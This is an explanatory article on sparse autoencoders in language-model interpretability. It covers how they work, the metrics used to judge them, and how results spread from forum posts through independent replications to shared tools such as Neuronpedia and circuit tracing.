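# Independent replications and shared tools in interpretability research

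## Sparse dictionaries and the places where results about them appear

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network represents about its input and how it computes an answer from that. From 2022, much of the field took up sparse dictionaries, a family of methods that split a network's internal activity into many parts. Only a few parts are active at any moment, and researchers hope a person can name each one. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one.

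Researchers announced many results about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in forum posts and on the website of the AI company Anthropic before, or instead of, sending them to a journal. Other people checked the results by rerunning code, training their own SAEs or arguing in the comments. Opinions differ on how well that worked. Judging it takes some knowledge of the method, the numbers researchers report and where they publish.

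### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each internal point, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a deliberately small model whose middle layer has 512 neurons, so each token's activation in that layer has 512 numbers, one per neuron.

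The texts that strongly activate a single neuron often have nothing in common, so it is hard to interpret a model one neuron at a time by looking for what those texts share. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image network, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

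The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the text, such as "this is Arabic script") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. This works because most features are absent from most texts, so two features that share neurons seldom interfere with each other.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. For example, a network might have one neuron that is either on or off, and receive four equally common kinds of text, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on the first kind, the network predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on the first two kinds, the network always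 splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. The team had tried to build models with readable neurons from the start, even forcing a single neuron to fire at a time, but gave up and looked for the directions in a finished model instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it from a larger set of latents. A latent is one entry of the learned dictionary, with a direction that it writes and a strength with which it fires. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, and their largest had 131,072. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths:

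f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a learned offset. The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and multiplying by it gives each latent a score for how far the activation points along that row. Adding b_enc shifts the scores, which in effect sets a threshold for each latent. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. The result f is a long list of strengths, most of them zero in a well-trained SAE. The second half, the decoder, turns the strengths back into an activation:

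x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its strength, and puts the offset back. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, while the network under study stays fixed:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it makes the code sparse. For example, suppose that activations have only two numbers, the offset is zero, and three latents write the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly with the first latent at 1.2 and the second at 1.6, or with the third alone at 2. The strengths add up to 2.8 with the first two latents and 2 with the third, so using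 the third alone gives the lower loss.

The penalty makes latents fire too weakly. With λ = 0.2, the loss in the toy case is lowest when the third latent fires at 1.9 instead of 2, because the weaker firing reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. This is shrinkage, which Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe as one of the two characteristic failures of the standard loss. If the columns of W_dec could grow freely, training could halve the penalty without changing the output, by halving every strength and doubling every column. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fixed the columns at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced that rule with a penalty that multiplies each strength by the length of its column. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse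 Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK version keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

SAEs learn without labels or a list of features to find, so a latent may match a feature of the network, part of one, or nothing in particular. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both the latent and the property it may capture, which makes it easy to assume the match that a study is supposed to establish.

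### What researchers measure

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, explains why measurement is hard here: the true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers have to rely on stand-ins, some of which later turned out to be faulty. The simplest is L0, the average number of latents active on one activation. For N activations,

L0 = (1/N) Σ (number of latents with f_i > 0)

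A low L0 means a person has few latents to look at for each token. The training loss uses the sum of the latents' strengths because L0 changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training.

Explained variance measures how much of the activations' variation around their mean x̄ the dictionary rebuilds:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 1, one that does no better than always predicting the mean activation scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Many papers report the fraction on its own and call it normalized error, which reverses the scale. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), for instance, 0 is perfect and 1 corresponds to predicting the mean.

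An activation can be nearly right in this sense and still lack the part that the network needs. Loss recovered tests for that. Researchers measure the network's loss at predicting the next token three times: running normally (H_orig), with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones (H_SAE), and with the activations set to zero (H_0). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define the score as

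loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

With invented losses of 3.0 for the normal network, 3.42 with rebuilt activations and 5.0 with zeros, the score is 79%, the same as Bricken and colleagues reported for their main dictionary. Gao and colleagues object to using zeros as the comparison, because zeroing the main channel between layers damages a model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet GPT-4 running on the rebuilt activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

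A dead latent is one that never fires. Over a sample of activations,

dead share = (number of latents with f_i = 0 on the whole sample) / (number of latents)

Dead latents tend to stay dead because ReLU is flat for negative scores. As Chaudhry and colleagues explain, a latent whose score is always negative receives no signal that could change it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents during training, and others added ghost gradients, an extra training term meant to revive them. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Figures from different papers are not always comparable because the samples differ. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million examples, while Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts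 latents that never fire on its evaluation set, and *Mind the Tail* also includes those that fire very rarely.

These numbers trade off against one another, so none of them means much alone. The table gives Anthropic's results for three SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on the same layer of a four-layer model and differing only in λ.

| λ | L0 | Normalized error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
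| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

A fair comparison between two methods needs several SAEs from each, at different sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 20 and 200. They also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing, because it could have a separate entry for each one.

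### What a latent dashboard shows

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers usually open its dashboard, a web page of evidence about that latent. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts dashboards for many models, shows the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and the share of tokens on which it fires at all. Visitors can also try their own text. The site's guide, *SAE Features*, also mentions correlated neurons and two lists of tokens, those the latent makes more likely to come next and those it makes less likely.

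One Neuronpedia page describes a latent for the word "dashboard". The promoted tokens it lists are spellings and fragments of that word, with scores of up to 2.17. The suppressed tokens, including "wine" and "bite", form no pattern, and their scores are no stronger than −0.36. The latent fires on 0.003% of tokens.

The short label on a dashboard is often written by another language model that has read the latent's strongest examples. Karvonen and colleagues score such labels by having a model predict, from the label alone, which unseen texts will activate the latent. However, the strongest examples can make a latent look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues examined one that seemed to represent Arabic script, and found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic script where its activation was above 5, but only 25% were where it barely activated.

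### Reproduction, replication and independent test

That Arabic latent also shows the difference between three kinds of checking that people often confuse. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. One kind of checking is reproduction, which means running the original code or weights again to get the reported result. Here, that would mean downloading the same dictionary, running it over the same text and getting 81% again. Reproduction guards against typing errors and missing files, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the original code, because the rerun would repeat it.

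A replication repeats the study with new code, a new model or new data. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random starting point, trained a new dictionary on it, and searched for a counterpart to the Arabic latent. They found one whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's over about 41 million tokens, so the latent did not depend on a single training run. But both models were trained on the same text, so a method that only picked up patterns in the text would also have found the same pattern twice.

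An independent test checks a claim with a method that could fail where the original method would not. An SAE learns only from activations, not from what the network does with them afterwards, so Bricken and colleagues could test the Arabic latent independently by setting it to zero and running the rest of the model. The model's predictions of Arabic script got worse, which need not have happened if the latent reflected only the training text.

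The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. This served as a baseline, a simpler or random alternative that a method must beat for its result to count. The SAE learned some latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others for which the team found no sensible description.

One team ran all of these checks, so the terms describe what changes between two studies, not who carries them out. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between recurrence and meaning in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. The fact that a latent recurs across runs does not show that its label is correct.

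### Where results appear

LessWrong is a public forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on human reasoning, and it has long published work on AI too. Nobody has to verify a technical claim before it is posted, but readers can check it afterwards in comments and votes. LessWrong asks users to vote for what they want to see more of, and gives more weight to users who have received many votes themselves. A high score therefore shows that established users are interested in a post, and is only indirect evidence that its result is correct.

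LessWrong also holds an annual review of posts that are one to two years old, which it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Posts with at least two preliminary votes go into a month of written reviews, and those with at least one review go to a final vote. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether later work has invalidated a post. One commenter on the December 2025 announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, objected that the procedure selects the best posts and doesn't try to falsify the popular ones. Another replied that a popular post with a poor review result is easy enough to spot. The site does display well-received critical reviews next to the winning posts.

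The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is narrower. According to its 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts. Everyone else had to submit a post and wait for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope for promotion. The founders preferred a forum to a journal because it allowed immediate publication and what they called "distributed rating of quality". Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong.

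Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which does not require outside peer review. The site carries full papers, such as *Towards Monosemanticity*, and much less substantial pieces. In early 2025 it listed two long studies of how Anthropic's models compute, a preliminary note on crosscoders (sparse dictionaries trained jointly on several layers or several models), and a collection of small updates.

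Those roughly monthly updates open with a request to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) and *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeat the 2024 wording. Some updates are more substantial. The April 2024 update set out a complete new recipe for training SAEs, with default settings for others to copy, and the team mentioned in passing that it had not tested every choice separately.

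Academic channels check work more before publication, though how much they check varies widely. arXiv is a free public repository of manuscripts whose moderators check whether a submission is a scholarly work in the right subject area but do not review its claims. Workshops are small meetings, usually attached to a large conference, whose organizers recruit reviewers for short or unfinished papers. The main machine learning conferences send each paper to several reviewers and let the authors respond before a decision. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* went through this process at ICLR, and *SAEBench* at ICML, both in 2025. Journals work similarly but without a common deadline, so an editor can ask for another round of experiments. Authors commonly post a manuscript on arXiv before submitting it for review, so other groups may already be building on it when review begins.

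## How sparse dictionaries spread from a forum report to common use

At almost every step in the spread of sparse autoencoders, other groups were building on a result before a conference had accepted it, and some of the most influential results were never presented at a conference.

Research on sparse dictionaries goes back to the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues applied a related method to a language model in 2021. Interest grew in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested building models without superposition, using a sparse dictionary to find the features of a finished model, or combining the two.

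### A test on simulated data

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted their first results from the dictionary approach on LessWrong as *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They called the post an interim report and wrote that they were publishing early so others could build on it in parallel.

They wanted to know whether an SAE finds the features that produced a set of activations, or just some other directions that happen to rebuild them well. Nobody can check this on a real language model, so they made artificial activations. They drew random directions to serve as the true features, twice as many as there were numbers in an activation, and made each activation by adding up a few of them at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The team then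 trained an SAE on these activations and compared its directions with the true ones, using a score called mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(g_i, d_j)

Here g_i is one of the n true features and d_j is the direction of one latent. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The formula finds the most similar latent for each true feature and averages the n cosines.

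The SAE recovered the true features almost completely, even when the dictionary had up to eight times as many latents as there were features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the SAE might reconstruct the activations well but still miss the features. The sparsity penalty had to be about right, but values across almost a factor of ten worked.

For real networks, the team needed other signs of a good dictionary. In the simulations, latents began to die when the dictionary became too large or the penalty too strong, and the loss stayed flat over the range of penalties that worked. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with each other when they were large enough. The team reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement between two dictionaries suggests that both have found the real features.

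None of these signs gave a clear answer on a small six-layer language model. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. The report gave "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with activations of 256 numbers represents more than 100,000 features, and warned that finding the features of a large model this way might cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all, because many readers seemed to ignore the qualifications.

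The post omitted code to save time. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so anyone who wanted to try the method had to write their own.

### Replications with open code

In a small update on April 30, 2023, the Conjecture researchers reported training an even smaller language model, whose main channel between layers was only 16 numbers wide. Its charts looked much more like those from the simulations. On June 2, Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham reported on the Alignment Forum that they had replicated the simulated experiments, and released their code for others to test and extend. They also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and, more recently, by Adam Shai. Bricken had commented on the interim report before it came out, and later became the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*. The method had therefore reached Anthropic at least four months before that paper appeared.

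Two weeks later Cunningham posted *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), which covered the language model experiments. The team had trained its own six-layer model, with a main channel 32 numbers wide, and repeated all the core results. It also found that some latents had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, while the rest matched no better than random directions would. Larger dictionaries contained more latents of both kinds, but the number without a counterpart grew faster. An average such as MMCS therefore falls as the dictionary grows, even though the number of latents with a counterpart rises.

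The replication also explained away one of the original findings. In the interim report, larger dictionaries had needed larger penalties, so the good settings formed a diagonal line on the authors' charts. They took this to be a real complication that would make the settings harder to choose. In fact it came from their code, which divided the penalty by the number of latents m:

‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/m)‖f‖₁

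Doubling the size of the dictionary halved the penalty on each latent's strength, so λ had to double to compensate. When Cunningham's team stopped dividing the penalty by dictionary size, the same λ worked for a wide range of sizes. Sharkey accepted the correction and called the division "pretty silly". Rerunning Conjecture's code would have produced the same diagonal lines.

The evidence that the latents meant anything was still informal. The texts that activated them most strongly often had a clear theme, but the team had not compared the latents with neurons or with the output of simpler methods. Cunningham wrote that nothing significant could be said until someone made that comparison. It would cost a few thousand dollars in fees for a commercial language model, so the team asked readers of the post for funding. They also invited readers to follow the work in a public discussion thread.

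### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

That comparison appeared in a full paper in September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey. They trained SAEs on two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and worked mostly on the residual stream, the main channel between layers.

The team measured how readable a latent is with an automated procedure from OpenAI. A language model labels the latent, then uses the label to predict the latent's strength on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The team scored 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four baselines: single coordinates of the activation, random directions, and the statistical methods principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

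The latents scored far better than the baselines in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Many individual scores were also modest. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57, for a description about the number 5, and the worst scored −0.11. The paper suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, or that the scoring procedure might be at fault because it is based only on what activates a latent, not on its effect on the output.

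They therefore tested the effect on the output separately. They gave the model sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and versions with a different name in place of Bob. Then they copied the strengths of a few latents from one run into the other and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the new name. Changing a few latents moved it further than changing the same number of PCA components. This is stronger evidence than a readable description, because the SAE never saw the task during training. The team put its code on GitHub.

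*Towards Monosemanticity* followed on October 4, on Anthropic's own site. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic methods of dictionary learning before they settled on the SAE. They chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful method might dig out information that the network itself has no way of reading, whereas an SAE is built much like a layer of the network. They credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one option among several. (They also wrote that Sharkey's team had studied a one-layer model, when it had six layers.)

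Anthropic did not release its trained models, but it made replication easier in other ways. The team trained its language model on the Pile, a public collection of text, instead of on internal data. It added an appendix of practical advice, published browsable pages for the latents of 90 dictionaries, and invited outside researchers to comment on the work.

Three days later Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The two teams had studied different parts of different models with separately written code. Cunningham's team had trained its SAEs on 10 million tokens and Anthropic on 8 billion. Only Anthropic reset dead latents during training. Huben thought both teams had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, and called this "a form of replication".

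The method worked in two quite different settings, but the teams did not choose it independently. Both had followed the interim report, so any weakness in the SAE itself would have affected both. Sharkey saw the two papers as partial vindication of Conjecture's policy at the time, which was to publish quick and rough results. Sharkey estimated that the interim report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. The top of that range is forty times the bottom, so the estimate is little more than a guess, but even four months is a modest claim for a report that both papers built on.

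### Nanda's replication and the rare latents

Anthropic invited several outsiders to comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*, including Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who decided to replicate the work. A summary of the replication appeared on the same page as the paper, and Nanda published the full account as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023).

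Nanda used a different one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons and a different activation function, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens. Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. The dictionary recovered 92% of the loss, but replacing every activation with the mean recovered 25%, so a good part of that 92% was easy to get. Of the first eight latents that fired reasonably often, six seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and titles in title case, and another on phrases like "and I". Nanda acknowledged not having studied interpretability rigorously, but concluded that the core results seemed to replicate.

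The exception was a large group of latents that almost never fired. They made up about 60% of Nanda's dictionary, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found that such latents made up only 7% of Anthropic's main dictionary. Those in Nanda's dictionary had no obvious meaning, and removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

Nanda found that the encoder directions of these rare latents, which determine when they fire, were almost all the same. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them fired. But their decoder directions, which determine what they add to the output, had little in common. Nanda then trained a second dictionary from a different random starting point, and its rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction as those in the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages.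 When Nanda forced a new dictionary to avoid that direction, a new group of rare latents formed around a different one.

Nanda took the agreement between random starts as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model", while Bricken and colleagues thought the rare latents were an artifact of training. Both views appeared on the same web page, but neither Nanda nor Bricken's group could say what the direction was. Nanda also disclosed that, because of a bug, the code had not kept the decoder's columns at length one, which might have affected other results.

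A commenter on Nanda's post soon suggested that the rare latents might be in the process of dying. A latent that does nothing useful still adds to the sparsity penalty whenever it fires, so training pushes it to fire as rarely as possible. If one direction minimizes firing, all such latents will drift towards it, and if a researcher rules out that direction, they will drift towards the next best. The drift slows as the latents fire less often, because training updates a latent only when it fires. The rare latents in Nanda's dictionary did not have the unusually negative thresholds found in Anthropic's, which counted against the idea, but Nanda still found the argument persuasive.

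In February 2024, Anthropic published a short note explaining what the direction was. The rare latents put nearly all of their encoder weight on neurons in the language model that are only weakly active on any text. The encoder first subtracts an offset, b_dec, which gives a neuron that is always close to zero a constant nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign on that neuron then lowers the latent's score by the same amount on every token. For example, if 20 such neurons each have a constant value of −0.1, a weight of 0.5 on each lowers the score by 1 everywhere. These weights can therefore act as a second threshold, which silences latents that never learned a useful output during training.

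If this explanation is correct, Nanda and Anthropic were each partly right. The direction did depend on the language model, because the model determines which neurons are quiet, and so it reappeared from every random start. But the model did not represent it, and the rare latents were a by-product of training, as Anthropic had thought. The note called this "a potential account" and reported that some of its implications had been confirmed on larger models. The exchange took about four months, and none of it went through a journal or conference.

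### Open dictionaries and larger models

Nanda had released two trained dictionaries, the training code and an online tutorial, so people could examine latents without training anything. In December 2023 another forum post offered further dictionaries and code for training more. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* followed in February 2024, with a set of dictionaries for an older OpenAI model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The dictionary for its first layer has 24,576 latents, and Neuronpedia still served it in 2026.

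Forum users quickly applied the method in Conjecture's report to other kinds of models. By the end of April 2024, posts linking back to the report described tests of SAEs on models that process images and on a model that plays the board game Othello. The Othello result was discouraging because the SAEs found only 9 of the 180 features that describe the state of the board.

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that the method could be scaled up. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. According to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao's team then trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, about a thousand times as many as Nanda had used, and kept nearly all of them alive. The team used the TopK rule, an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013. One step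 that kept latents alive was starting each latent with the same direction for reading and writing. Anthropic arrived at the same step at about the same time and published it in one of its updates.

OpenAI released its code and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but only a viewer for the latents for GPT-4. Outsiders could therefore replicate the method but not rerun the GPT-4 experiments, since they had neither the model's activations nor the dictionary. Google DeepMind went further that summer by releasing Gemma Scope, a large collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download. With both the model and the dictionaries available, researchers without much computing power could run experiments on a reasonably modern model.

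### Transcoders

SAEs describe what a network represents at one point, but not how it computes one representation from another. Most of the difficulty in tracing that computation comes from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons. An SAE latent usually involves many neurons, so tracing how one latent affects another through an MLP means following all of them, and their responses change with each text.

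Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), replaced the MLP altogether. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding its input:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z(x) lists the strengths of its latents. The authors credited the idea to two earlier works that had proposed transcoders without exploring them, one of them by Anthropic's interpretability team.

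With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is a simple product:

contribution = z · (d · e)

The earlier latent fires at strength z and writes in direction d, and the later latent reads from direction e. The dot product d · e depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.3 and the earlier latent fires at strength 2, the later latent's score goes up by 0.6. A researcher can therefore identify which latents are connected, and then see which connections matter on a given text.

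This would be of little use if the latents were harder to interpret, so the researchers shuffled 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and judged each without knowing its source. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. With samples of this size that is a tie, which was enough for their purpose. Their comparison of accuracy against sparsity was somewhat less even-handed because, as they acknowledged, they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for SAEs.

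### How far formal publication lagged behind

By the time transcoders appeared, researchers were used to building on work that had not passed peer review. The table compares the date each of six works above first became public with the date of the conference that published it, if any. Gaps are in calendar months.

| Work | First public appearance | Formal publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | December 2022, forum post | none | – |
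| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023, arXiv | May 2024, ICLR | 8 months |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023, Anthropic's site | none | – |
| Nanda | October 2023, forum post | none | – |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | April 2024, forum post | December 2024, NeurIPS | 8 months |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024, arXiv | April 2025, ICLR | 10 months |

Eight to ten months was long compared with the pace of the work, though it is not long for academic publishing, and much of it reflects the conference calendar rather than reviewers' time. The clearest case is Cunningham's paper, which was a workshop poster in December 2023 and came out as a conference paper, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), the following May. By then, Anthropic had published its own paper, Nanda had replicated it, the rare latents had an explanation, and people were already using the GPT-2 dictionaries. Reviewers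 may have improved the paper, but their decision came too late to affect whether others took up the method.

Half of the works in the table have no formal version, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, the source of Gao and colleagues' baseline SAE. The interim report did reach reviewers indirectly, 17 months later, through the conference paper, which uses the same method and shares an author with the report.

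### Circuit tracing in 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic combined dictionaries and transcoders into a method for tracing how a model arrives at a particular answer. The method used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. For a given prompt, it produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly active latents and whose arrows show how much each one contributes to the next. Anthropic published the method and a long set of case studies on its own site, a few months after its preliminary note on crosscoders.

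Outside work followed the pattern of 2023. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and applied them to a task that researchers already understood well. Goodfire could therefore compare its graphs with an accepted answer, which Anthropic could not do in its case studies on its own commercial models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built an open tool, Circuit Tracer, while on a fellowship program at Anthropic. Anyone can use it through Neuronpedia to produce a graph for their own prompt on models such as Gemma 2 2B.

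### What was in use by late 2026

SAEs were still in wide use in the autumn of 2026. Neuronpedia let users search more than 50 million latents and other directions, and held over five terabytes of data about them. Companies had contributed some of the dictionaries. Alibaba had released a set for its Qwen models. Google DeepMind had published negative results about SAEs in 2025 but still produced Gemma Scope 2, which included SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3. A group at Fudan University had covered Llama and a DeepSeek model. Individuals had trained many of the others, often for very recent models. David Chanin, for example, had contributed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

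But the newest tools on the site were no longer sparse dictionaries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published on May 7, 2026, says that SAEs and attribution graphs had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because somebody still has to interpret the output. A natural language autoencoder avoids this step by representing an activation as ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model writes a description of the activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried most of the information.

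In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) warned that these autoencoders can confabulate false statements, and asked readers to develop tests that are hard to game. Neuronpedia was by then serving Anthropic's autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Anthropic had released a library for training more. Lin and Chanin also fed the directions of SAE latents into the autoencoder's first model, which was not designed for them. Sometimes the resulting description matched the texts on which the latent fired. They didn't know why, and advised readers to take the finding "with a massive block of salt".

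Two months later, on July 6, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, which picks out words that a model is working with internally but has not written. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spiders" at the top of its list while the model works on the answer.

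Researchers have to fit a lens to each model separately. After the interim report of 2022, it took almost six months for anyone to release working code. This time Anthropic provided a library, and Neuronpedia added ten more models within a week of the launch. It soon had lenses for 36 models to download under a permissive license, and it asked outside contributors for more. Neuronpedia also reported on an early attempt at a smaller-scale natural language autoencoder, which Andy Xu had trained on a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The Neuronpedia team found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts. They could not use it to reproduce one of the more complex findings, that a model plans ahead when it writes poetry, and asked to hear from any reader who could.

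## Three views on how interpretability results should be checked

In open checking, researchers publish early, release their code and trained weights, and let anyone test the result. Neuronpedia relies on this approach when it asks readers to reproduce a finding. Critics of the field want stricter scientific standards, so that authors rule out more alternative explanations before they publish. A newer proposal, permanent public review, would keep peer review and add a shared record of criticisms and replications that people could extend at any time.

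People who disagree about how to check interpretability results often work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the branch of the field that explains a network's behavior by its internal parts. Its authors include Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and Stephen Casper of MIT, who had criticized work by both Nanda and Anthropic two years earlier. Casper had thanked Nanda and Anthropic's Chris Olah for commenting on that criticism. Nanda has warned newcomers not to defer to the survey too much, because its opinionated authors wrote their own sections.

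### Publish early and let others check

Nanda's replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* was an early example of open checking, a practice Nanda argues for in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Some interpretability methods produce useless answers when misapplied, and authors may not realize which details matter. Readers therefore need to know exactly what the authors did, and they can consult the code where the text is unclear. Nanda asks authors to provide code that runs on a fresh machine, links to the weights and data, and a notebook showing how to run the main parts.

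Authors still have to check their own work. Nanda tells them to verify at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning and, if they can, to reimplement the critical ones in a different way. Publication is no substitute for these checks, because in Nanda's view many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading". Nanda judges evidence by whether it should change a reader's mind, so even a few examples that the authors read by hand can count. By that standard, careful replications of shaky results and failed replications of popular ones both add to knowledge, though Nanda notes that many reviewers seem to disagree.

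The argument for early publication is also about speed. In other advice to new researchers, Nanda points out that most projects start in confusion and need many rounds of experiments, each depending on the last. Believing something false for a while does little harm if the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. The argument for early publication applies this reasoning to a whole field. But Nanda accepts less rigorous work only while a researcher is exploring. Once there is a definite hypothesis to test, Nanda wants more quantitative evidence and randomly chosen examples.

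Anthropic's team uses informal updates to report on work it expects to publish more about, and to make minor points that would probably never become a paper. One update from April 2024 proposed a new training loss for SAEs that accounts for how strongly each latent affects the model's output. The team had tried it briefly on a one-layer model, and the latents seemed about as good as usual. The team did not expect to return to the idea for several months, so it suggested that someone else investigate in the meantime.

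An informal channel also makes it easy to withdraw advice. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several training tricks from earlier updates no longer helped after the team fixed bugs and made other changes. The same update commented on an outside group's SAEs for a model that plays Othello. Those SAEs used about 60 to 100 latents at a time to rebuild activations of only 128 numbers. In the Anthropic team's experience, latents in such SAEs tend to have several meanings when they fire weakly. The team suggested the kind of analysis that Bricken and colleagues had used on the Arabic latent.

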